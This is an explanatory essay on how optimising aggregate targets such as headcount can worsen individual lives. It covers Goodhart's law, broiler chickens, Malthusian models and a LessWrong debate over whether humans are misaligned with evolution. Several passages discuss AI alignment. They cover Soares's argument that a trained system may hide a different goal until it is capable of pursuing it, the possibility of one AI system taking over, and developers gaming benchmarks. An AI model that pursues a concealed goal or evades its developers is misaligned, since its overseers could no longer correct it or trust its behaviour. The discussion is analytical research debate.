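# Why a growing population can mean worse lives: aggregate targets and individual welfare

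## Optimisers, population totals and individual welfare

An aggregate target is a single number that sums up a whole group and that some process raises by favouring whatever scores higher on it. Population size is an old example. Governments have tried to raise it, and biologists often treat it as a rough sign that a species has done well. But a process that selects on the total alone can raise it while the lives of the individuals it counts get worse. Versions of this problem appear in evolutionary biology, economics, animal breeding, population policy, moral philosophy and machine learning, mostly under different names.

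Humans and farm chickens are obvious examples of very large populations. About 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026, up from one billion in 1804. *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere* (Bennett, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of domestic chickens alive in 2016 at 22.7 billion. That is about fifteen times the number of red-billed queleas, the most abundant wild bird, and probably more than any other bird species has ever reached. *Utilizing Flaxseed as an Antimicrobial Alternative in Chickens*, a later review of poultry disease, gives 27 billion for all poultry. In the 1850s, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals had a total weight of about 200 million tonnes, roughly the same as humans and domestic mammals together. Humans and domestic mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals have fallen to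 about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute's account of the same study.

Broiler and human populations have both risen steeply, but their members live very different lives, which these figures don't measure. A broiler, a chicken raised for meat, lives five to seven weeks; its wild ancestor, the red jungle fowl, lives three to eleven years in captivity. Bennett and colleagues describe a bird whose breast muscle has outgrown its legs, heart and lungs, and which often goes lame. They cite one study in which keeping broilers for nine weeks instead of five multiplied the death rate by seven. Human life expectancy was about 73 years in 2020.

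Headcount does not depend on how long each animal lives, either. People ate around 66 billion meat chickens in 2016, but only about a third as many were alive at any one time, because farmers empty each shed every six weeks and can refill it several times a year. If the chickens lived half as long and farmers kept the sheds full, twice as many would live and die each year, but the number alive on any given day would stay the same.

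### Optimisers, targets and proxies

An optimiser is any process that keeps picking the options that score higher on some measure. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes a simple version in which a function f scores each option and the agent chooses arg max f(a), the action a with the highest score. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that real agents, who live inside the world they are trying to steer, ever face such a clean function. A looser definition is enough for population totals, in which things vary and those that score higher persist. Natural selection fits this definition even though nobody is choosing, because the variants that leave more copies are the ones still around later.

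Suppose a café owner tries a new menu every month and keeps either the old or the new one, depending on which brought in more money. This routine is an optimiser. Its target is the measure that decides which option stays, in this case the month's takings. Takings are the target even if she tells everyone, sincerely, that she wants a friendly neighbourhood place.

Takings are also a proxy, a measure that somebody pursues because it usually goes along with what they really want. People come back to a café they like, so takings and customer satisfaction tend to rise together. Takings are an aggregate metric too, meaning one number computed over a whole group, such as a count, a sum or an average. The regular who paid two pounds more for a smaller sandwich increased the sum despite getting a worse deal.

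Training a deep-learning model means reducing a cost function, a numerical measure of the model's errors. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out that this makes a measure the target by definition.

### Three people, three ways to add them up

Headcount is the number of individuals alive. Individual welfare is how well a life goes for the individual living it. Total welfare is the sum of individual welfare across the population, and average welfare is that sum divided by headcount.

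Suppose we could measure welfare on a scale where zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. In outcome A, Ana and Ben share a piece of land and each has a welfare of 8. In outcome B, Cleo lives there too, so the land has to feed three people, and each has a welfare of 6. Outcome C is the same as B, but with a poorer harvest.

| Outcome | Welfare of each person | Headcount | Total welfare | Average welfare |
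|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Ana and Ben | 8, 8 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| B: Ana, Ben and Cleo | 6, 6, 6 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| C: Ana, Ben and Cleo | 5, 5, 5 | 3 | 15 | 5 |

An optimiser that maximises average welfare picks A over B, while one that maximises headcount or total welfare picks B. C has more people than A but less total welfare, so an optimiser that maximises headcount picks C over A, while one that maximises total welfare picks A.

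Total welfare equals headcount times average welfare. If two people each have a welfare of 8, adding a third multiplies headcount by 1.5, so the total rises only if the average stays above 8 ÷ 1.5, or about 5.3. Headcount rises however far the average falls. An optimiser that maximises headcount would therefore choose three people at 1 over two people at 8, and would even choose three people at minus 4, whose lives are bad for them.

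Ana and Ben are worse off in B than in A on any of these measures. Whether Cleo's life makes up for their loss is a question for population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. The average has its own limitation, since it doesn't show how welfare is distributed. Welfare levels of 14, 2 and 2 give the same average and total as B.

No instrument measures welfare directly, and comparing one person's welfare score with another's is contentious even without bringing in chickens or other animals. Headcount is appealing as a target partly because a census can establish it without anyone agreeing on what makes a life good.

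### What people want, and what they would reject

Welfare is not the same as getting one's preferred outcome. If Cleo is Ana's daughter, Ana may readily accept the drop from 8 to 6 and prefer B, even though her own welfare is higher in A. Preferences also rest on guesses about what an outcome will be like, so someone can want a job in the city for years, get it and be miserable. Philosophers who define welfare as getting what one wants bring welfare and preference closer together, but they still have to decide whether Ana's wishes about Cleo count towards Ana's own welfare.

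People also value things that are not amounts of anyone's welfare, including concern for others, fairness and freedom. Most people would care whether the outcome was B or one with welfare levels of 14, 2 and 2, although the headcount, total and average are identical. They would also care if a governor assigned all three people in B their work and forbade them to leave, even if each somehow still had a welfare level of 6. A target that captured welfare perfectly would leave these values out.

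That makes it hard to say when the members of a population are against an outcome that has a higher total. Provisionally, we can say that individuals *reject* an outcome if they would not choose it over an available alternative, knowing what it was like to live in it. The definition requires this knowledge to rule out choices based only on a description of the outcome, and it requires the alternative to be available so that nobody counts as rejecting a decent life merely because they can imagine a better one.

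Rejecting an outcome in this sense is a much weaker judgement than finding life not worth living. Ben can reject B because A was available and still be glad to be alive. People can reject an outcome regardless of how it came about. For example, they can reject a crowded valley even if they filled it themselves through decisions that were each reasonable.

The definition has gaps. Cleo cannot reject B in favour of A, because she does not exist in A. Ana, if she is Cleo's mother, may not reject B even though she is worse off in it, so rejection and loss of welfare are separate claims and need separate evidence. A broiler chicken cannot answer a hypothetical question, so the claim has to rest on signs such as lameness and bone disease, which are good evidence of poor welfare but only indirect evidence of what the bird would choose.

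### Where Goodhart's law comes from

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody uses it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who spent many years at the Bank of England and originally made the observation about monetary policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

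In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. A 1972 Bank of England paper by L. D. Price gave some grounds for confidence, concluding that its equations explained past movements in the stock of money well enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* re-examined the Bank's earlier findings in the light of later events, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy". The 1984 text is a reprint of a paper Goodhart first presented at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies the paper as the first to mention Goodhart's law.

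Goodhart later explained his observation in a first-person encyclopedia entry, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). Central banks wanted to control inflation and needed a target they could influence more directly. Each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income in cash terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. An oil shock and a property crash could explain some of this, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. He summarised that a pattern in past statistics usually breaks down once the authorities try to use it to control something.

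Some of that pattern would probably have appeared without any pressure. When a bank picks the steadiest of several relationships, some of that steadiness is due to chance and will not last. Goodhart did not claim to have ruled this out. He called the line "humorous" and "throwaway", and said that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He did suggest two ways a target can go wrong. The people being controlled change their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities, who want to announce a success, may distort their own behaviour or ignore others' manipulation of the figures.

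### A wrong target and a spoiled proxy

A target can be a poor guide to individual welfare from the start if it has an omitted attribute, which is something people value that the target leaves out. The café's takings, for example, never included the cook's evenings. A more elaborate menu may earn more straight away and keep the cook in the kitchen until midnight, and this requires neither cunning nor a long search for higher scores. Headcount is a similarly poor guide whenever the easiest way to add people is to spread the same food more thinly, as in outcome B.

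A proxy can predict an outcome well until a policy targets it. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives an example about population. People buy wedding rings before weddings, and births tend to follow weddings, so ring sales one year predict births a year or so later. If a government restricts ring sales to slow population growth, couples marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the births happen anyway. Ring sales predicted births only because of the customs of the time, and the policy gives people a reason to drop the custom of buying rings.

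Population growth has historically been a reasonable sign that lives were improving. Europe's population grew from about 100 million in 1700 to over 400 million in 1900, partly because child mortality fell. In London, the share of children who died before the age of five fell from 74.5% in 1730–1749 to 31.8% in 1810–1829. But a ruler who aims to increase the population can do so by saving infants or by banning contraception, because preventing a death and forcing an unwanted birth add equally to the total.

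AI benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions for comparing models, are a current example of the same problem. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes how scores lose their meaning, and increasingly measure the tuning, once developers train on public data that contains the test items, report results selectively or tune models to raters' tastes.

Optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how widely an optimiser searches for higher scores on its target, makes a proxy unreliable. A café owner who compares two menus will probably keep the one that customers liked better. If she tries two hundred, she may well find one that hides the service charge. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the problem, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which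 it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how likely very large gaps between measure and goal are.

We can tell a wrong target from a spoiled proxy by checking how the target and welfare moved together before anyone selected on the target. If they were already unrelated or moved in opposite directions, optimising the target less strongly only slows the damage, and the target has to change. If they moved together closely until selection began, the measure may still be useful to someone who optimises it less strongly or only monitors it.

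Real cases often mix the two. On an ordinary farm a heavier chick is often a healthier one, so weight can be a rough proxy for a bird's condition until breeders push it too far. But a breeder who selects only for weight at slaughter has no reason to find out how the bird would fare at ten weeks, because it is dead by then.

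## Whether eight billion humans count as a success for evolution

People disagree about what natural selection selected humans for, and about whether 8.3 billion humans are a success by that standard, because there is no breeder who can explain the choices. Many people in this debate work on AI risk, and they care about the question because humans are the only known case in which an optimiser produced minds that make long-term plans of their own.

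### Two ways of keeping score

Inclusive genetic fitness is, roughly, how successfully an organism passes on its genes, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives who carry the same genes. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that natural selection favoured this fitness in our ancestors all along and still didn't produce creatures who pursue it. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and couldn't have reasoned about how either spread their genes. Humans can, but that reasoning mostly doesn't motivate them. "Instead, they invent condoms", Soares writes in a passage quoted at the start of *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (Cannell and TekhneMakre, 2023), a written dialogue on the forum LessWrong.

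Soares draws a lesson about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers want. Developers could train a system hard on some measure and see it behave well, yet end up with a system that has a different goal. The difference might become apparent only once the system was capable enough to achieve that goal by other means.

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, thinks Soares has the result backwards. If success is measured by the number of copies of the genes that make us human, and a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. With 8.3 billion people alive, a typical great ape species would then have fewer than about 830,000 members. Cannell says Soares is criticising a detail of the design and ignoring the score. A species can score very high even if most individuals fail to reproduce or don't care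 to.

Cannell takes failure to mean extinction. A species might become so clever that it lost interest in having children and died out. If that happened often, he argues, we should find traces of other species that got as far as we did and then vanished, and we don't. This is a fairly weak test because, as a commenter under Cannell's post pointed out, intelligence may be rare, in which case we would find no traces either way.

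Much of the disagreement between Cannell and his pseudonymous critic TekhneMakre is about the baseline. Cannell compares humans with other apes, while TekhneMakre compares each person with what that person could have done. For example, a man with two children could have donated sperm every week for years, and he probably knows this and doesn't mind. TekhneMakre counts only a few people as serious fitness-maximisers, including the most prolific sperm donors, women who freely decide to have a dozen children, and perhaps Genghis Khan. Humans can outnumber other apes ten thousand to one even when hardly any humans try to spread their genes.

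Cannell offers an argument meant to make human motives irrelevant. People have reshaped the world to suit their wants for about 10,000 years. If those wants differed greatly from what genetic fitness favors, all that reshaping should have ruined the world's score by genetic fitness. That score is enormous, so Cannell concludes that any mismatch can't have mattered much.

This is hard to fault as history, but it is a weaker guide to the future, because a proxy that is about to fail can have an excellent record. The café's takings tracked customer satisfaction until it introduced a menu that hid the service charge. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises Goodhart's law in the comments on Cannell's post for this reason. The more power a system has to remake the world, the further it can go into situations where two things that used to rise together no longer do. His human example is people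 uploading their minds to computers and leaving no DNA behind.

Byrnes also notes that the historical record fits many targets equally well. For example, selection could have favoured copies of DNA molecules, or copies of the same information in any form. A future of uploaded minds would score zero on the first measure and might score very high on the second.

Cannell answers that none of this has happened, and that a predicted failure isn't evidence for the prediction. TekhneMakre replies that people's present intentions are already evidence. People acquired technology for their own reasons, and more copies of human DNA were a by-product. TekhneMakre argues that what people do once they have the power to choose shows what they want.

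### Copies and shares

TekhneMakre also rejects Cannell's measure, because natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, whatever happens to the total number of copies. A gene that gains share usually gains copies too. TekhneMakre gives the example of a hypothetical gene A that can gain share without gaining copies. Carriers of A reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but each copy of A makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less.

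Suppose, for illustration, that before A appears, each individual leaves one surviving offspring on average, and that offspring inherit A from a single parent. Carriers always leave 5% more offspring than non-carriers. A also reduces everyone's number of offspring in proportion to the share of carriers, p, with a 20% reduction when everyone carries it. A non-carrier therefore leaves 1 − 0.2p offspring on average, and a carrier leaves 1.05 × (1 − 0.2p).

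| Share carrying A | Offspring per non-carrier | Offspring per carrier | Average offspring per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 75% | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Almost 100% | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The ratio of A carriers to non-carriers grows by 5% every generation, however badly the population is doing. If A starts at 1%, it reaches 50% after about 94 generations and 99% after about 188. Average offspring per head falls throughout, to 0.84 of the starting level (1.05 × 0.8). Selection doesn't undo the damage afterwards, because a lone non-carrier in a population of carriers leaves 0.80 offspring while its neighbours leave 0.84.

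At 0.84 offspring per head, a population shrinks by 16% each generation, and only about 17% of it remains after ten generations. A also takes over in TekhneMakre's original version, but there the harm depends on the number of copies of A, so it eases as the population shrinks, and the population need not die out. If a full-sized population of carriers suffers the 20% loss, carriers will exactly replace themselves once their numbers have fallen to about 24% of that size.

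TekhneMakre pairs A with a gene B that does the reverse. Suppose carriers of B leave 5% fewer offspring than non-carriers, but B raises everyone's offspring by 20% when universal. A population made up entirely of carriers would leave 1.14 offspring per head, up from 1, but selection still eliminates B because carriers leave fewer offspring than non-carriers.

Something like gene A happens in nature. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala takes an example from an evolution textbook. Some fruit bushes evolve a trunk, which lets them shade their neighbours and take the water and nutrients. Trees gradually replace bushes. Once only trees remain, they shade each other, and each spends energy on wood that a bush would have spent on fruit, so the average plant leaves fewer offspring than before.

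One commenter objected that relative frequency is an absurd standard, because a gene that cut its species from a million individuals to ten would get a perfect score if it spread to all ten. Such a collapse would be a disaster for the species, but the example doesn't show that selection would have stopped the gene.

Cannell's better reply is that selection also works on larger units. Local groups and species compete, and a gene that harms its group too much may vanish with it. He also mentions that organisms have evolved defences against genes that spread at the expense of the rest of the genome. TekhneMakre accepts that larger units can be selected but thinks the vast majority of selection happens between genes within a species. Michael Wade's experiments with flour beetles showed that selection between groups can change population size when an experimenter imposes it, but they didn't show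 how strong such selection is in the wild.

Relative frequency cannot measure the success of a whole species, because the shares within a gene pool always add up to 100%. If everyone on Earth had twice as many children, the population would grow much faster, but no gene's share would change. By this measure, eight billion humans are neither a success nor a failure, so Soares's argument has to rest on what individuals do. Cannell's count can measure a species' success, but selection within the species does not reliably increase that count.

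### When selection does increase numbers

Selection does sometimes increase numbers. TekhneMakre concedes that while a species still has room to expand, selecting for share comes close to selecting for number of copies. According to some theorems, selection also maximises numbers in a population that has no room left.

*Natural Selection and Fitness Entropy in a Density-Regulated Population* (Desharnais and Costantino, 1982) summarises the main results, which Roughgarden established in 1976 and Ginzburg in 1977. In these models, fitness means a genotype's growth rate per head, which falls as the population gets more crowded. Under the theorems, selection settles on a mix of genes that gives a local maximum of the equilibrium population size, meaning that any small change to the mix would lower the number of animals the environment could sustain.

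Suppose a common type of animal stops increasing when the total population reaches 1,000. A rare type then appears that stops increasing only at 1,100. The common type is just replacing itself while the rare type can still grow, so the rare type spreads. This pushes the total past 1,000, and the common type starts to decline. Selection has favoured the type that tolerates more crowding, and headcount has risen as a result.

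When animals carry two copies of each gene, selection can keep more than one version of a gene in the population. In one of Desharnais and Costantino's examples, the environment could sustain 750 animals with two identical copies or 1,500 with two different ones. A population with only one version of the gene therefore levels off at 750. If both versions are present, selection brings them to equal shares. Half the animals then have two different copies, and the population levels off at 1 ÷ (0.5/750 + 0.5/1,500) = 1,000.

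Ginzburg's conditions are that every genotype can grow when the population is very sparse, that its growth rate falls as total numbers rise, and that the rate becomes negative when numbers are high enough. They also assume that growth depends on how many other individuals there are, regardless of their genes. Gene A violates that assumption, and so does a tree that shades its neighbours.

In Roughgarden's (1971) model in *Density‐Dependent Natural Selection*, selection in mild environments leads to a high carrying capacity, the number of individuals that an environment can sustain, even when that means slower growth. In harsh seasonal environments, selection instead leads to fast growth and a lower carrying capacity.

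*Genetic analysis of a population of Tribolium. IX. Maximization of population size* (Desharnais, Dennis and Costantino, 1990) tested the prediction on laboratory populations of flour beetles. One strain was wild type, and the other had two copies of a gene variant that makes beetles sensitive to corn oil. Their flour contained 5% corn oil. Each population began with ten males and ten females in a half-pint milk bottle. The starting share of the sensitive variant ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and the experimenters counted the beetles every two weeks for 68 weeks.

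In the mixed bottles, the sensitive variant soon settled at a share of about a quarter. According to the theory, these bottles should all have levelled off at the same number of adults, and higher than either pure strain. Instead, the mixed populations levelled off between the pure wild-type populations, which had an estimated equilibrium of 78 adults, and the pure sensitive ones, which had 44. A single curve for all the mixed populations implies an equilibrium of about 60, although they differed from each other more than chance would explain.

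The mixed bottles had more beetles than those with only the sensitive variant, so half of the prediction held up. But selection kept the sensitive variant in bottles that would have held more beetles without it.

The evidence has limits. Some mixed groups did not differ reliably from one of the pure strains, and numbers fluctuated so much that a sensitive population would outnumber a wild-type one about 13% of the time. Flour beetles also eat their own species' eggs and pupae, which the theory leaves out because it has no age groups. Desharnais and colleagues suggest that a theory combining genetics with random fluctuations might still fit their data. A result for one gene in one species can't refute a theorem, but it makes it risky to assume that real populations meet its conditions, even in a bottle at constant temperature.

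Where the theorem does hold, the average animal at the maximum only just replaces itself. That is what makes it an equilibrium.

### Whether selection has a target at all

Sotala objects to the premise, shared by Soares and Cannell, that selection aims at fitness. He thinks fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not a goal.

He imagines breeding moths for a pale colour. Out of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a light variant, 48 have one light and one dark copy, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder keeps all the light moths, three-quarters of the mixed ones and half the dark ones. If each moth she keeps contributes a hundred gene copies, the 120 light copies become 5,400 and the 80 dark copies become 2,600, so the light variant has a fitness of 45 and the dark one 32.5. The breeder was selecting for pale colour, and the fitness figures measure how strongly she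 favoured it, so it would be strange to say that she was selecting for fitness.

In nature the favoured trait keeps changing. Pale peppered moths were common in England until soot blackened the cities and gave dark moths the better camouflage. When the air cleared, pale moths became common again. We could still describe selection as having a single target, the share of the next generation, just as a café that keeps soup in January and salad in July is selecting on takings throughout. But the café owner can look up the takings and then decide what to sell, whereas a variant that spreads through selection has higher fitness by definition. Calling fitness the target is correct only in that sense, and it gives us no reason to expect a mind that cares about fitness.

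We should expect minds to care about the particular things that selection favoured. For humans, Sotala's list of these includes enjoying sex, wanting children and wanting to look after them. He argues that humans still have these desires, and that contraception did not suddenly separate sex from having children. Before contraception, people limited their families by infanticide and neglect, and foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have had smaller families than farmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, gives a different account in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which Sotala quotes. He argues that human behaviour still roughly matched what selection favoured after farming arrived, and diverged from it later, during a fast burst of new technology that included contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the comparison with evolution in their 2025 book,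 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Sotala makes a good case that people wanted small families long before they had the pill. But that doesn't show that this preference still promotes fitness. A preference that formed in forager bands could, without changing, lead to too few births in a modern city, which is close to what Soares was worried about. Sotala sees weak evidence that a trained AI system would keep pursuing what it was selected for, because developers, unlike nature, can hold their selection criteria constant.

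*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* accepts that humans did not end up pursuing genetic fitness, but argues that natural selection must be able to produce minds that pursue an abstract goal in unfamiliar surroundings. People plan careers over decades, for example, to win prestige in professions that didn't exist a century ago. The paper also raises the possibility that "status" is just our name for whatever people turned out to seek, in which case their pursuit of it would not show that evolution had aligned them to a particular goal.

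By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had moved somewhat closer to Sotala's view. TekhneMakre no longer wanted to say that humans are misaligned with evolution, because evolution doesn't plan or judge which futures are good. But TekhneMakre still claimed that a process can select very strongly for one thing and produce a planner that pursues another. Humans are an example of this even if they frustrated no one's intentions.

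### Whether individual differences cancel out

Cannell gives a further reason for ignoring individuals. In the dialogue, he claims that a population can be perfectly aligned even when nearly every member is almost completely misaligned. This can be true, although it sounds contradictory.

Suppose a million agents each push on some outcome, such as the size of the next generation. Each has the same pull of 0.01 towards a larger one, plus a private pull of size 1 that is equally likely to point up or down, independently of the others. In any single agent, the private pull is 100 times stronger than the shared one. Across the population, the shared pulls add up to 10,000. The private pulls mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 1,000, because the typical size of a sum of independent pulls grows with the square root of their number. The population therefore moves steadily towards a larger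 next generation, even though you could barely detect that tendency in any one agent.

A smaller population would move the wrong way more often. With only 10,000 agents, the shared pulls add up to 100 and the private ones typically also total about 100, so this would happen about one time in six.

Now suppose all million agents acquire the same distraction, which pulls each of them 0.03 the other way. Together, these pulls total −30,000, making the net pull −20,000. Adding more agents would make the net pull more negative, because a bias they all share does not cancel out.

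The bias need not be identical in everyone. If the private pulls of any two agents had a correlation of 0.0001, their typical sum would rise from 1,000 to about 10,000, as large as the shared pull. At a correlation of 0.01, it would be about 100,000. Cannell's averaging works only if people's departures from pursuing fitness are almost completely independent. That may be plausible for a fondness for chess, but it is much less plausible for schooling, city life or contraception, which affect huge numbers of people at once.

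Cannell wants the argument to apply to a world with many AI systems, whose individual faults would average out. He grants that it fails if a single system takes over. It would also fail for any fault the systems shared, and systems with similar training could well share some.

### Falling birth rates as a test

Birth rates are falling almost everywhere at once, which suggests that people's reasons for having fewer children may not be independent. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Its medium projection is for a peak of 10.29 billion in 2084. This is still the latest edition, because the UN has postponed the next one to 2027, according to *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, a newsletter from [Re]Group.

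The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think fertility has fallen faster than the UN projected. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports on their 2026 paper, *Terra Incognita*. The UN projected 2.23 children per woman worldwide for 2026. After adjusting for recent birth registrations, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick get 2.19 at most, against a replacement level of about 2.20, the rate at which a population holds steady in the long run. They acknowledge that the gap is within measurement error and put more weight on the trend. If current trends continue, they expect the world population to peak at around nine billion in about 2056, close to the UN's low scenario of 8.95 billion in 2053.

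They also found a long-term decline in fertility in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they studied. Thailand was at 0.87 children per woman in 2025, Colombia at 1.01 and Iran at 1.35. None of the causes they considered, from housing costs to smartphones, seemed enough to explain the whole decline. They tentatively suggest that modern societies make large families more expensive and reduce the disadvantages of childlessness. If that is right, the same pressure affects billions of people, and adding more people will not average it out.

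By Cannell's count, humans' score is still rising and will keep rising for another thirty to sixty years. If women then had 1.5 children each, below the 2.1 needed to replace the population, nine billion people would take about 28 generations, or some 800 years, to dwindle to 830,000. So if only extinction counts as failure, no birth statistic that anyone now alive will see could show failure.

Soares can point to the spread of small families as evidence that people have fewer children when they can choose. But a fall in the worldwide average that was equal for everyone would not change any gene's relative frequency, which depends on who has more children than whom. One commenter on Cannell's post argued that groups with large families will replace groups with small ones, and noted that world fertility, then 2.3, was still above replacement. Another replied that cultures change much faster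 than genes and that no community has proved immune. World fertility has since fallen close to replacement or below it, which favours the reply for now, but a few decades are too short to show what selection would do over centuries.

A couple who stop at one child lower humanity's headcount and their own genes' share, but may be happier for it. TekhneMakre feels revulsion at the thought of a humanity made up entirely of copies of TekhneMakre, although that would be the best possible result for TekhneMakre's genes. If everyone in the world woke up tomorrow with chronic back pain, and births and deaths went on as before, everyone would be worse off, but Cannell would still count 8.3 billion people and no gene would have lost any of its share to another.

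## How a population grows while its members get poorer

Population growth itself often makes people worse off, because they share something that does not grow with the population. The classic example is food from a fixed area of land.

### A valley with a thousand rations

Suppose a valley yields 1,000 rations of food a year, however many people live there, and they share the food equally. One ration per person per year is subsistence, the amount at which births equal deaths. The population grows when people get more than that and shrinks when they get less.

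Suppose also that each person's welfare is the natural logarithm (ln) of their rations. With N people in the valley, each has a welfare of ln(1,000 ÷ N). Welfare is zero at one ration and rises by 0.69 every time rations double, so an extra ration adds a lot to the welfare of someone who has one and very little to that of someone who has fifty.

| People | Rations each | Welfare each | Total welfare |
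|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.91 | 7 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.30 | 230 |
| 368 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 368 |
| 700 | 1.43 | 0.36 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Headcount peaks at 1,000, the largest number the valley can sustain, and everyone then has a welfare of 0. Average welfare is highest with the fewest people possible, here one person with 1,000 rations. Total welfare peaks at 1,000 ÷ 2.718, or about 368 people, each with a welfare of 1.

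Adding one person to a population of N lowers each existing member's welfare by about 1/N, so together they lose about 1. Total welfare therefore rises as long as the newcomer's own welfare is above 1. Past 368 people it is below 1, so the total falls. An optimiser that maximises headcount still adds another 632 people, which reduces total welfare from 368 to 0.

If the harvest doubles to 2,000 rations and the population stays at 1,000, each person has two rations and a welfare of 0.69. But a headcount maximiser keeps adding people until there are 2,000 at a welfare of 0, unless something like a guaranteed minimum ration stops it. In this valley, an optimiser that maximises total welfare also uses the whole gain to support extra people, going from 368 to 736, all at a welfare of 1. Under both targets, people eat no better than they did before the harvest doubled, whether or not the larger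 population is better overall.

Setting welfare to zero at subsistence simplifies the arithmetic, but real populations need not work that way. A population can hold steady while people live comfortably, if they marry late and have few children, or while they live badly, if they have many children and many of those children die.

### The same crowd with nobody aiming at it

In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus described how a population could end up at subsistence without anyone wanting that. When people have more food, they can raise more children and more of those children survive, until the larger population uses up the extra food.

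Suppose the valley's population grows by 3% a year for every point of welfare above zero and shrinks by 3% for every point below. The valley starts with 1,000 people on one ration each. Then a better plough doubles the harvest.

| Years after the plough | People | Rations each | Welfare each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 693 |
| 23 | 1,410 | 1.42 | 0.35 | 490 |
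| 46 | 1,680 | 1.19 | 0.17 | 290 |
| 69 | 1,830 | 1.09 | 0.09 | 160 |
| In the long run | 2,000 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The generation that got the plough benefits from it, but half of each person's remaining gain disappears about every 23 years, and about 95% is gone after a century. Their great-great-grandchildren still have the plough but only one ration each. The valley ends up in the same state that a headcount maximiser would have produced, although each couple only raised the children it could feed.

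The economists Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, set out a more general version. Income per worker is y = (AX/L)^α, where X is the amount of land, L the number of workers and A the level of technology. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, determines how steeply income falls as workers crowd onto the land. People spend a fixed fraction γ of their income on children, and each child costs ρ to raise, so each adult raises γy/ρ children. The model gives every child a single parent, which means that the population holds steady when each adult raises exactly one child. That happens when

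y = ρ/γ.

Technology does not appear in this formula. A better plough raises income temporarily and the population permanently, but long-run income depends only on the cost of a child and the share of income people spend on children. Halving that share would double long-run income.

The same reasoning applies in reverse when people die. If an epidemic killed 400 of the original valley's 1,000 people, the 600 survivors would have 1.67 rations each until births restored the population. Ashraf and Galor give the example of the Black Death, which in their model makes survivors richer only temporarily.

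Living standards need not fall as smoothly as in the table. In *The Invisible Cliff*, Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder (2014) modelled a farming society that settles new land. At first the society has surplus food, and its birth and death rates stay constant, sometimes for a long time. Then food runs short, and within a brief period mortality rises and fertility falls. The society then stays in a Malthusian phase of indefinite length, with a lower quality of life. A larger founding group or higher fertility shortens the period of surplus, while more land or better yields extend it. Its length does not depend on how sensitive births and deaths are to hunger, so the society could get very little warning. This is only a model, but it suggests that a few comfortable centuries are weak evidence that a population has escaped Malthusian limits.

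The feedback continues only if output per head falls as people are added and births rise and fall with income. If every newcomer to the valley could clear a new field as good as the old ones, the population could grow without making anyone poorer. If the thousand people with the new plough had gone on raising only enough children to replace themselves, each would have kept two rations for good.

### Density and income before 1500

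If Malthus was right, then before industrialization, places with better technology should have had larger populations but not richer people. Ashraf and Galor tested this on countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500.

A dense population may also invent more, so they needed a measure of technology that population had not caused. They used the number of years since most people in a country's present territory took up farming. Following the geographer Jared Diamond, they argue that an early start let some people stop producing food and work on things like writing and metal. Countries that began earlier did have better communications, industry and transport in the year 1000.

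Using data on 147 countries in the year 1500, they found that a country that had been farming for 1% longer had a population density 1.09% higher, after allowing for land quality, latitude, access to water and continent. To try to rule out a hidden factor behind both early farming and dense population, they also predicted each country's start date from the number of wild plants and animals in the region that people could domesticate. The effect on density was larger with this method, at 2.08% in the 96 countries with data.

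Income estimates exist for far fewer countries. The next table uses only those countries and shows how much higher population density and income per head were for each 1% more time since farming began.

| Year | Countries | Density | Income per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 1.01% | 0.11% |
| 1000 | 26 | 0.83% | 0.07% |
| 1500 | 31 | 1.34% | 0.16% |

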